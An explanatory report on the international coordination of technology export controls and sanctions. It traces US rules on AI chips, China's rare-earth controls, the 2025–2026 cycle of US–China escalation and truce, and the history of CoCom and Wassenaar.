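# International coordination of technology export controls and sanctions: thresholds, crisis channels and mutual limits

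## What export controls and technology sanctions are

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may leave a country or reach certain users. A technology sanction is a restriction on a named state, firm or person's access to technology, meant to change the target's behaviour or penalise it. Both mostly cover dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the United States introduced its first peacetime export controls in 1949. Since the 1970s, groups of exporting states have coordinated their controls, mainly to slow the spread of weapons. In the 2020s, the United States and China began using such rules against each other. The United States restricts advanced chips and the machines that make them, while China restricts rare earths and other minerals. The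 two governments have few agreed limits on what either may control or what would justify retaliation, few channels for urgent questions, and no common definitions.

### The path of one AI chip

A company in California may design an AI chip that a factory in Taiwan makes and a data centre in Malaysia runs. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. The first question is whether US law covers the chip and, if so, the second is whether the particular shipment needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers the first question and keeps it strictly separate from the second, since many goods under US jurisdiction can be shipped without a licence.

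The first question is easy to answer in California, because US law covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it later travels. This includes unpublished technology, such as the design data that the company sends to the factory. To answer the second question, an exporter starts with the control list, the technical list of items that need an export licence. The US list, called the Commerce Control List, gives each item a code. Entry 3A090 covers powerful AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers built around them, with numerical technical thresholds for which chips are included. Items under US jurisdiction that aren't on the list are classed as EAR99 and usually need no licence.

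The finished chip, however, is made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. It can still fall under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The rule can cover an AI chip in two ways. The chip may itself be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to US law, or it may come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of listed American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, which BIS says includes testing equipment. A single essential testing machine made directly from listed American technology or software can therefore bring a Taiwanese factory's AI chips under US law, whatever country they are bound for.

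BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also set out checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. Under these rules, a factory that ships certain advanced logic chips must presume that they are data-centre AI chips under entry 3A090 unless it can show otherwise. The presumption matters most when a designer describes a powerful chip as a less powerful one. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for designers it has not approved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

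Next, a manufacturer outside the United States builds the chip into a server, along with parts of American origin. The de minimis rule extends US controls to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The threshold is 25 per cent of the product's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones. Suppose the server is worth $300,000 and contains $60,000 of controlled American parts. That is 20 per cent, so the rule covers a shipment to Iran but not one to Malaysia. A part counts only if it would itself need a licence for that destination, so the same server's percentage can vary with where it is going. For some goods, including certain chipmaking machines, any American content is enough. The foreign direct product rule works independently, so an AI server it covers is still controlled even if the percentage is low.

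By the time the server is ready to leave for Malaysia, jurisdiction is settled and the licence question takes over. It has several parts.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend on its destination. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The buyer's nationality can also trigger a licence requirement, even when the destination does not. BIS (2026) told exporters in May that they need a licence whenever the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

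The American end-user list, the Entity List, names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For some listed firms, BIS also applies broader versions of the foreign direct product rule, which cover many foreign-made goods if the firm is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. A September 2025 rule would extend the list to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

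Finally, controls can depend on how the chips are used. Until November 2026 the Malaysian operator could have rented its chips over the internet to a Chinese company without breaching US export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power, to companies with headquarters in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster note that the rule counts linked data centres together, that it applies to a change of use after delivery, and that the de minimis rule provides no exemption. BIS (2026)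 said the purpose was to stop companies using remote access to get around the rules on physical shipment.

A licence requirement can be much less restrictive than a ban, because the government can still approve exports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a January 2026 rule, moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The chip stayed on the control list, but licence applications became more likely to be approved.

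China now has counterparts to most of these instruments. Its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs a dual-use control list and a list of barred end users, and regulations in force since December 2024 let it act when third countries pass on restricted Chinese goods. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) says this system is modelled in many respects on the American one, but that Beijing probably cannot yet enforce it abroad to nearly the same degree.

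### Where a control becomes a sanction

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta drew the standard distinction between export controls and trade sanctions in a June 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation and international security. Trade sanctions apply to an individual state or end user and are meant to bring about a specific change in its behaviour.

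Export controls and sanctions differ in whether they apply to everyone or to a particular target, and in whether they aim to deny a capability or to change behaviour. The American chip controls are neither a classic control nor a classic sanction, and could be called targeted denial. They are aimed mainly at China, as a sanction would be, but as Washington originally presented them, they did not require China to do anything. They were meant to keep a capability out of its hands for as long as possible.

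Targeted denial is not new either. The Foreign Service Journal quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 defined export controls as a tool of economic warfare for reducing another country's military strength by enough to justify the cost to one's own side. The country-neutral tradition SIPRI describes belongs to the supplier regimes, the informal groups of exporting states that agree on what to control, but American law has always also included controls aimed at adversaries. SIPRI concedes that the tension between the two approaches has always existed, but argues that it has come close to breaking point.

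The aim of export controls has changed. According to SIPRI, the Trump administration has used them as bargaining chips in trade negotiations with China. China has used its own to retaliate against American chip restrictions and later American tariffs, and to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It also imposed them on European companies over arms sales to Taiwan, a day after the EU had announced sanctions on Chinese firms. In each case, the target could in principle get relief by changing its behavior.

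China's measures against the United States show how much export controls and sanctions now overlap. One clause of a 2024 MOFCOM announcement bars, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It is an export control in form, but it targets a single country. The ministry has suspended it until 27 January 2027, as Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. In April 2025 MOFCOM also put 16 American organisations on its export control list and barred dual-use exports to them, a measure it has also suspended, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A separate "unreliable entity list" is a sanction under any definition, because it bans 11 American organisations from all trade with China and from new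 investment there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes this ban.

MOFCOM tied the suspensions for both groups of organisations to its trade talks with Washington, and they run for two months from 10 November 2026. The American suspension of the ownership rule covers almost the same period. If a half-owned subsidiary of a listed firm was a security risk in September 2025, nothing except the state of the talks seems to have made it less of one since. A measure that is imposed or suspended depending on the state of a negotiation works as a sanction, even when its legal basis is security.

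Some American analysts see less need for the distinction. *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ranks sanctions and export controls together as the United States' strongest offensive economic weapons. It adds that such weapons lose force as governments use them more often and less precisely. SIPRI worries instead that once other states suspect a control is really leverage, they have less reason to trust the next one, even if it really does concern missiles or nerve agents.

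### Chokepoints

These rules have little effect unless the state imposing them controls something that others cannot easily get elsewhere. A chokepoint is a product or service that one country or coalition dominates and that buyers cannot replace quickly. The Carnegie Endowment places the two main chokepoints at opposite ends of the same supply chain, with China dominating raw and refined materials upstream and the United States and its partners dominating advanced chips downstream.

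Rare earths, a family of seventeen metals, are the easier case to measure. Their most important use is in strong permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, drones and fighter aircraft. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China accounted for 60 per cent of the world's mined output of magnet rare earths in 2024 and 91 per cent of refined output. Its share of finished magnets is almost 95 per cent, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. China's share is therefore smallest in mining and rises at each later stage. A country that opens a mine still has to send the output to China for refining or build its own refinery, and then faces the same choice for magnets.

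China's share of refining has begun to fall. *美国投资关键矿产，中国仍占主导* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, relayed a Reuters report of IEA data that put the share at 85 per cent in 2025, down from more than 90 per cent in 2023. The IEA's own summary confirms a modest decline and attributes it to new American projects and higher Malaysian output. According to the same data, China would still have 70 to 73 per cent in 2035 even if every planned refinery opened on time.

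No single country controls the chokepoint in the chip supply chain, so no single market share can measure it. American firms supply designs, software and some of the tools, Taiwan has the leading factories, and Japan and the Netherlands make other essential machines. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US leverage depends on protecting American and allied intellectual property with the help of those partners. This leverage has delayed Chinese progress in AI but has not stopped it.

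Using a chokepoint also weakens it. Chinese firms stockpiled chips, set up shell companies and invested in domestic substitutes. Buyers of Chinese gallium and germanium also stockpiled, and probably got some supplies through third countries. How long each side's leverage lasts depends on how fast the other can build a replacement, and refineries and chip factories both take years to build.

### Two coordination problems

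"Coordinating export controls" can mean two quite different things.

Suppliers coordinate to deny a rival some technology because, if only one refuses to sell, the rival buys from another and the first loses the sale for nothing. The Foreign Service Journal cites a former CIA economist's recollection that the agency was consistently pessimistic about Cold War controls on the Soviet Union, because the United States often failed to persuade other suppliers to join and Moscow usually found substitutes within its own bloc. Supplier regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, exist to keep buyers from switching suppliers.

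Rival governments coordinate to keep their measures against each other within bounds. They need some way to stop a licensing change by one government from shutting car factories in a third country because the other misread the change or felt bound to respond. They can do this without agreeing on what is dangerous, trusting each other much, or giving up their controls.

Coordination among supplier countries can make it harder to negotiate with the country they target. US rules on chipmaking equipment are an example. One class of lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, falls under US law if it contains any American content and is bound for advanced chip production, unless the country that first exports it has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, according to a BIS footnote. Three governments now control equipment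 that one could hardly control alone, which makes the controls more painful to the target. But they are also harder to offer as a concession, because Washington can suspend an American rule in a deal with Beijing but not a Dutch one.

An ally that gave up sales for security will also hesitate to do so again after seeing the United States trade a similar control for tariff relief or mineral shipments.

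The conflict is more serious when suppliers form a coalition to hold back one named country, because that gives the country a strong reason to build chokepoints of its own. A control list that applies to all destinations is less provocative, and the rival may even adopt it. China already belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and SIPRI suggests that members of the other regimes review its stalled applications to join, while conceding that this would be very hard at present. The suggestion is more plausible for missile parts than for AI chips, because the dispute over chips is about China's access to them.

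The missing mechanisms would mostly address the second problem. A performance threshold, a technical number above which an item needs a licence, would let companies and foreign officials work out what a rule covers. A retaliation threshold, the point at which one state treats another's economic measure as grounds for a response, would help governments tell routine tightening from measures that warrant a response. A crisis channel between named officials would let one side ask what a new rule means before reacting to it, and advance notice would give it time to ask. Shared definitions would clarify words like "suspension". According to Xinhua's report, exporters to the 16 American organisations must still apply for a licence while the measures against those organisations are "suspended", which an American reader might not expect. A mutual limit, a restraint that each side keeps as long as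 the other keeps its own, would set out in writing what each government must not do and what happens if it does it.

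## How the United States and China escalated and paused in 2025 and 2026

For a decade before 2025, the United States added Chinese companies to its Entity List at a rising rate. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts an average of 10 additions a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the companies had helped Russia get around export controls, so not all of the growth reflects policy on China's own technology. China passed an Export Control Law in 2020 and in 2023 began requiring licenses to export gallium, germanium and graphite.

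Cui Fan, a professor of trade law in Beijing, wrote a detailed Chinese account of what followed, published in English as Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Cui belongs to an expert group that advises MOFCOM, and he defends MOFCOM's decisions throughout. His dates mostly match those of CSIS, and the two accounts differ mainly over which side was responding to the other.

### Tariffs, rare earths and ethane, April to June 2025

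On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including 34 per cent on Chinese goods, and warned that any country that retaliated would face more. On 4 April China matched the 34 per cent tariff, listed 27 American organisations and began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in heat-resistant magnets.

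CSIS treats the licensing as a reaction to the tariffs, and the timing supports that, but Cui stresses that China's announcement did not name the United States. MOFCOM's standard explanation is instead that rare earths have military uses and that controlling them is common international practice, according to a statement carried in October by the metals information service SMM. Because the licensing covered exports to every country, it slowed deliveries to buyers who had no part in the tariff dispute.

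Each side then added another 91 percentage points of tariffs before negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. Under their joint statement of 12 May, each side cancelled the 91 points and suspended 24 of the original 34 points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. That promise covered the rare-earth licensing only if the licensing was a countermeasure, and MOFCOM maintained that it was an ordinary security control.

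The US Commerce Department issued three guidance documents the next day. One stated that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere would breach American export controls. Another warned of possible consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models, and the third advised companies on how to keep their goods from being diverted. CSIS calls the Ascend document a clarification of existing rules. Cui reads the three documents together as an attempt to shrink the market for Chinese chips and models, in addition to the existing attempt to cut off Huawei's supplies. Neither account mentions any warning to Beijing.

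MOFCOM protested on 15 May. The Commerce Department then softened its press release to warn of the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, but did not change the guidance. MOFCOM protested again on 19 May and threatened firm measures.

In CSIS's account, the Ascend guidance broke the Geneva settlement, and China stopped all rare-earth exports in mid-May, after the guidance. Cui does not mention a halt and says only that, according to foreign media, Washington thought China was slow to resume exports. If exports had never recovered from the April licensing, the settlement may have been failing before the guidance, but neither account gives shipment figures that would show whether they had recovered.

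The United States replied on 23 May, ten days after the guidance. It imposed controls on ethane, a raw material for plastics, and blocked three shipments bound for China. By the end of the month it had also told three major suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers and had paused licences for sales to COMAC, China's state aircraft maker. BIS imposed the software and ethane controls through "is informed" letters, which tell an individual company that it now needs a licence. These letters are normally a narrow stopgap, and they go to the exporter, so the foreign government gets no notice.

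CSIS sees no clear security reason for controlling ethane and concludes that both governments were using export controls as bargaining chips. The software curbs lasted only a few weeks, but they led Beijing to move funding to Chinese developers of design software, and its sense of urgency continued after the curbs ended.

Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. China agreed to approve rare-earth export applications that met its rules, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time in talks with China that Washington had made any concession on export controls, which it had always called a pure security matter.

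CSIS adds that the United States committed, at least implicitly, to issuing no new export controls on China. Cui, however, reports that experts still disagree about whether the two sides ever had a formal or informal understanding against new restrictions during the talks. Interpretations of the autumn's escalation depend heavily on whether such an understanding existed.

### The Affiliates Rule

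Relations had begun to worsen over the summer. In July Nvidia announced that Washington would license sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and the US government had barred in April. Members of Congress objected within days. Others had already introduced a bill to require tracking and remote shutdown features in exported chips. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China. According to Cui, Beijing grew less hopeful of relief during these weeks and more worried about whether American chips were safe to use. He describes Beijing as reading the bill for signs of where US policy was going.

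On 12 September, two days before talks in Madrid, the Commerce Department added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. China opened two trade investigations the next day, one into imports of American analogue chips and one into American measures against its chip industry. The United States listed 11 more Chinese organisations on 16 September, the day after the talks ended. China added six American organisations to its own lists on 25 September.

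Four days later BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, adds listed firms' stakes together, so it covers a company in which one listed firm holds 30 per cent and another holds 20 per cent. Until then, the restrictions had extended only to parts of a listed company that were not legally distinct from it, such as a branch office, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025). A listed firm could therefore keep buying through a separate subsidiary.

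BIS cited this risk of diversion as its reason for the rule, which applied to listed companies of any nationality and took effect immediately. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the rule followed some months of speculation, so companies had some idea of what was coming but no text to prepare from.

By Cui's estimate, the rule raised the number of Chinese organisations under restriction from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some American firms complained that they could no longer tell whether their trading partners were covered, and suspended business with them. MOFCOM called the rule "extremely malicious in nature" and promised to take all necessary measures. Because the rule came two weeks after the Madrid talks, it looked to Beijing like a deliberate breach of whatever the negotiators had agreed.

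The rule's docket number suggests a less deliberate sequence. It begins with 250509. If that is a date in the usual format, BIS had a version on file by 9 May 2025, before the Geneva talks. The agency may have been finishing an old project, but that would not explain why the White House let the rule come out when it did.

### China's October rules

China's main reply took ten days. On 8 October, the day before it came, Washington had listed another 16 Chinese companies.

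MOFCOM issued seven announcements on 9 October. One put 14 American organisations on the unreliable entity list. Four required export licences from 8 November for superhard materials, additional medium and heavy rare earths, rare-earth processing equipment and raw materials, and lithium batteries and their graphite anode materials. Another took effect immediately and controlled transfers of rare-earth know-how, including to foreigners inside China.

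The seventh, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, went furthest. It was the first time China had applied its export controls to sales between foreign countries, and it borrowed three devices from American law:

- **A content threshold.** A listed item made abroad would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. One dollar's worth would be enough to control a $1,000 item.
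- **A technology rule.** Listed rare-earth items made abroad with controlled Chinese technology would need a licence too, wherever the rare earths came from, as the law firm White & Case explained in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.
- **An ownership rule.** China would in principle refuse exports to organisations on its control and watch lists, and to subsidiaries in which they held 50 per cent or more. The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the same clause covers foreign military users.

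The content and technology rules were to start on 1 December, but controls on listed items made in China applied immediately. Applications connected with advanced chips would be reviewed case by case. According to the compliance firm ChemRadar, this meant logic chips made with processes labelled 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with 256 or more layers. Foreign sellers would also have to give their customers a compliance statement, to pass the obligation down the supply chain.

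American officials said the rules had come "out of the blue". One told the *Financial Times* that nobody could have written anything so complex in two weeks and that the Affiliates Rule was only an excuse. Cui concedes that China had prepared the rules in advance. The December 2024 regulations already allowed MOFCOM to control foreign-made goods, and the Communist Party had called for more laws of this kind in 2019. But a government can have a rule ready for months and still issue it only in response to the other side. Washington may have done the same with the Affiliates Rule, judging by its docket number.

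The two sides also disagreed about whether China had gone further than the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was "taking on the world" because its rules applied to every country. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that an American equivalent would require a licence for every sale anywhere of a chip made with US technology. Cui replied that China's list of controlled organisations had only 82 names, 74 of them American, so its ownership rule would affect a few dozen affiliates, while the American rule would affect many thousands. Cui is right about ownership, but Doshi has the stronger case on the content threshold. The usual American thresholds are far higher than China's 0.1 per cent, and the zero threshold that Cui cites applies to particular goods, not to all trade with China.

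The two governments also gave conflicting accounts of whether Washington had any warning. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expressed surprise, while China said it had given notice through the two governments' export control dialogue. Cui believes both accounts and suggests that the message reached only one part of the American government. He offers no evidence for this, though it would explain how both sides could be speaking in good faith.

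Trump responded within a day, threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November.

### Nexperia and the cost to other countries

The Affiliates Rule was already part of a dispute in Europe. On 30 September, the day after BIS issued it, the Dutch government took powers over the management of Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands owned by China's Wingtech. Wingtech was on the Entity List, so the new rule would have put Nexperia under the same restrictions. Cui says the Dutch acted under American pressure and cited the rule. The Dutch government said publicly that it acted because it had found serious failings in how the company was run.

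In early October China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers, and a missing chip worth a few cents can delay a car's production. Carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. The disruption resulted from an American rule about subsidiaries, a Dutch order about the company's management and the Chinese export ban, none of which was aimed at the car industry.

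Carmakers had faced a similar problem in the spring. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the disruption that followed China's April licensing of rare earths threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

American licensing imposed costs too, including on American exporters. A March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies found that 56 per cent had waited more than 180 days on average for a licence decision and 54 per cent had lost business because of delays.

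### What each side suspended at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China's announcements. They issued no joint text, so the terms have to be pieced together from a White House fact sheet, MOFCOM's published remarks and the legal notices that followed. The law firm Morrison Foerster did this in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

| Measure | Suspended by | First suspension ended | Now suspended until |
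|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls of 9 October 2025 | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Bans on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Trade and investment bans on 11 American organisations | China | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

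The United States also halved its 20 per cent tariff over fentanyl. China ended its retaliatory tariffs on many American farm goods, kept 24 percentage points of its general tariff suspended and left 10 points in place. It removed 15 other American companies from its export control list. MOFCOM announced exemptions for Nexperia on 1 November and said on 9 November that it had acted to allow exports for civilian use.

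The two governments' accounts agree on the suspension of the October rules but differ on the rare-earth licensing of April 2025. The White House wrote that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, and called this "the de facto removal of controls". MOFCOM's remarks include no such commitment. Morrison Foerster concluded that the status of the April licensing was unclear and that China meant to keep its discretion. The Geneva talks in May had left the same doubt, and the later meeting at the highest level did not resolve it.

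The truce also did not cover China's controls on other countries. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan. CSIS cites public data suggesting that in the first two months Chinese exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent. Japanese firms process Chinese rare earths for American defence, car and chip companies, so the United States could still lose supplies because of a control aimed at Japan.

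### The extension and the Shenzhen meeting

CSIS describes all American export control actions that might affect China as effectively paused after Busan. The pause did not last the full year. By June 2026, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), MOFCOM was objecting to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip controls. The move was apparently the May guidance on buyers with Chinese parent companies. Washington could say it was only enforcing existing rules, and the published terms of the truce did not specify whether that was allowed.

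Bessent announced a two-month extension on 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent wanted time to see "if we could do a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China welcomed the extension as creating space for talks. BIS filed its extension notice on 5 November, four days before its suspension ran out. China announced most of its own extensions on 9 November and extended the gallium suspension separately on 24 November. The first clause of the 2024 notice that restricted gallium exports, which bans dual-use exports to American military users, has stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out.

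Both governments extended the truce while accusing each other of falling short. In a call on 6 November, Greer and Bessent told He that China must deliver the rare earths and other minerals it had promised at Busan. China expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). American courts had struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and Washington planned to replace them under another law. Beijing said it would adjust its own tariffs in response to any replacement tariffs, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported.

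On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, BIS issued its rule against using remote access to get around the chip controls. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, contrary to the two sides' "common understandings", and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The exchange closely resembled that of September 2025, when Washington had also presented a new rule as closing a loophole and Beijing had seen it as a broken promise, but this time the truce held.

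Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that they were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The meeting also brought no tariff changes, according to *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (China Briefing, 2026), although the two sides had been discussing a $60 billion package of reciprocal cuts since September. A new bilateral Board of Trade had held its first meeting six days earlier and was moving fastest on farm trade.

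Above all, the meeting did not settle what happens on 10 January. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani beforehand that the main issue was the conditions for an extension beyond that date, and that the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they reach no agreement, the Affiliates Rule will come back into force unless BIS acts, and the suspension of China's October rules will also end.

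China announced on 30 November that, from 29 December, exporters will need a licence for certain robots with four or more legs, for high-torque robot joints and for a wide range of software and know-how for legged robots. Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, lists the thresholds for robots, which include a weight of 80 kilograms with the battery, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour and a range of 15 kilometres. Meeting any one of them is enough to require a licence. Two-legged robots are outside the hardware rule unless they can combine into a controlled machine, but the software and know-how rules apply to them. Exporters whose robots come close to a threshold must declare the specifications.

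MOFCOM cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal and did not mention the American chip rule of two weeks earlier. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), MOFCOM said it had told the countries with which it has export control dialogues in advance. Exporters got 29 days before the rules took effect, whereas the Affiliates Rule had given them none. The controls also hurt China's own industry, and shares in the robot maker Unitree dropped by as much as 9.2 per cent. They are the first new Chinese export controls since Beijing promised "necessary measures" against the chip rule, but they apply to all destinations and may have been in preparation for a long time. American officials have no agreed way to find out whether they are the promised response.

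## How supplier countries agree on what to control

China set the speed, weight and range thresholds for its robot controls on its own. Many entries on national control lists take longer because a supplier regime agrees on them first. A member government proposes an item, with a technical description and a reason for controlling it. Engineers and licensing officials from the other members review the wording, ask who else makes the item and estimate how much civilian trade the control would affect. If every member agrees, the item joins the common list. Each government still has to write it into national law, and its officials then decide each licence application.

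Export control regimes have differed most over licensing. During the Cold War, Western governments needed each other's consent to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, whereas each member of a regime today decides for itself whether to license a sale.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc and, through a related body called ChinCom, from China. Members met regularly in Paris to negotiate the control lists. They never signed a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*.

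The committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block an addition to the list. Each decision applied to all members at the same time, so the Soviet Union could not stock up from members that were slower to impose controls.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by arguing that the item was no longer militarily significant or was unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration used one to let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, its partners did too, and some members ignored the rules.

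The United States kept trying to lengthen the control list. The early controls concentrated on products, such as computers and heavy trucks. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which shaped Defense Department policy, argued that the real danger was the know-how to design and manufacture products. The department then listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. This approach blurred the line between civilian and military uses, because the same know-how serves both kinds of factory. With a computer, officials could at least ask who was buying it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten controls even on personal computers with ordinary commercial uses. Members of Congress publicised cases in which Western equipment had reached Soviet forces, and officials responded by controlling an item whenever they were in doubt.

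The best-known violation came to light in 1987, after American analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had become much quieter. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state firm, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make submarine propellers. Toshiba at first refused the order but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government defended those sales, arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". In 1988 the US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

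CoCom had no dependable way to assure a company like Toshiba that its competitors were giving up the same sales.

### Three lessons for controls on China

One of three lessons that *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws from this history is that short control lists grow, and that members enforce long lists less well. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow embargo, but worse in the 1970s and 1980s. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In October 2023 it changed the performance thresholds for chips and extended licence requirements to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the paper, a former official describes fighting every day to keep the yard small.

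Countries targeted by export controls still obtain much of the restricted technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The Soviet economy was bad at using what it acquired, because factory managers risked missing their quotas if they adopted new methods. Chinese firms are much better at using the technology they get. The chipmaker SMIC has used older lithography machines to make 5- and 7-nanometre chips, and AI companies link many permitted chips together to do the work of fewer restricted ones.

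Export controls divide allies. CoCom's members quarrelled constantly even though they belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union and did at most 10 per cent of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is a far more important customer than the Warsaw Pact was, and many American allies do not regard it as a direct military threat.

The study supports its expectation of quarrels better than its argument that controls fail. One of its tests of CoCom is whether it stopped the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, which an embargo could hardly have done alone. The study's own evidence is more favourable to CoCom on whether it delayed the Soviet Union. Philip Hanson, an authority on Soviet technology imports, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, and a Defense Department official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed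 to a lead of two to five years. The study also suggests that controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation, but its examples show only that Chinese firms have innovated under controls, not that they would have innovated less without them.

### Wassenaar: a shared list and separate licences

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, and a larger group of states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement two years later. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and has 42 participating states, including Russia, India and South Africa but not China. The arrangement has no named targets, though most of its members had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

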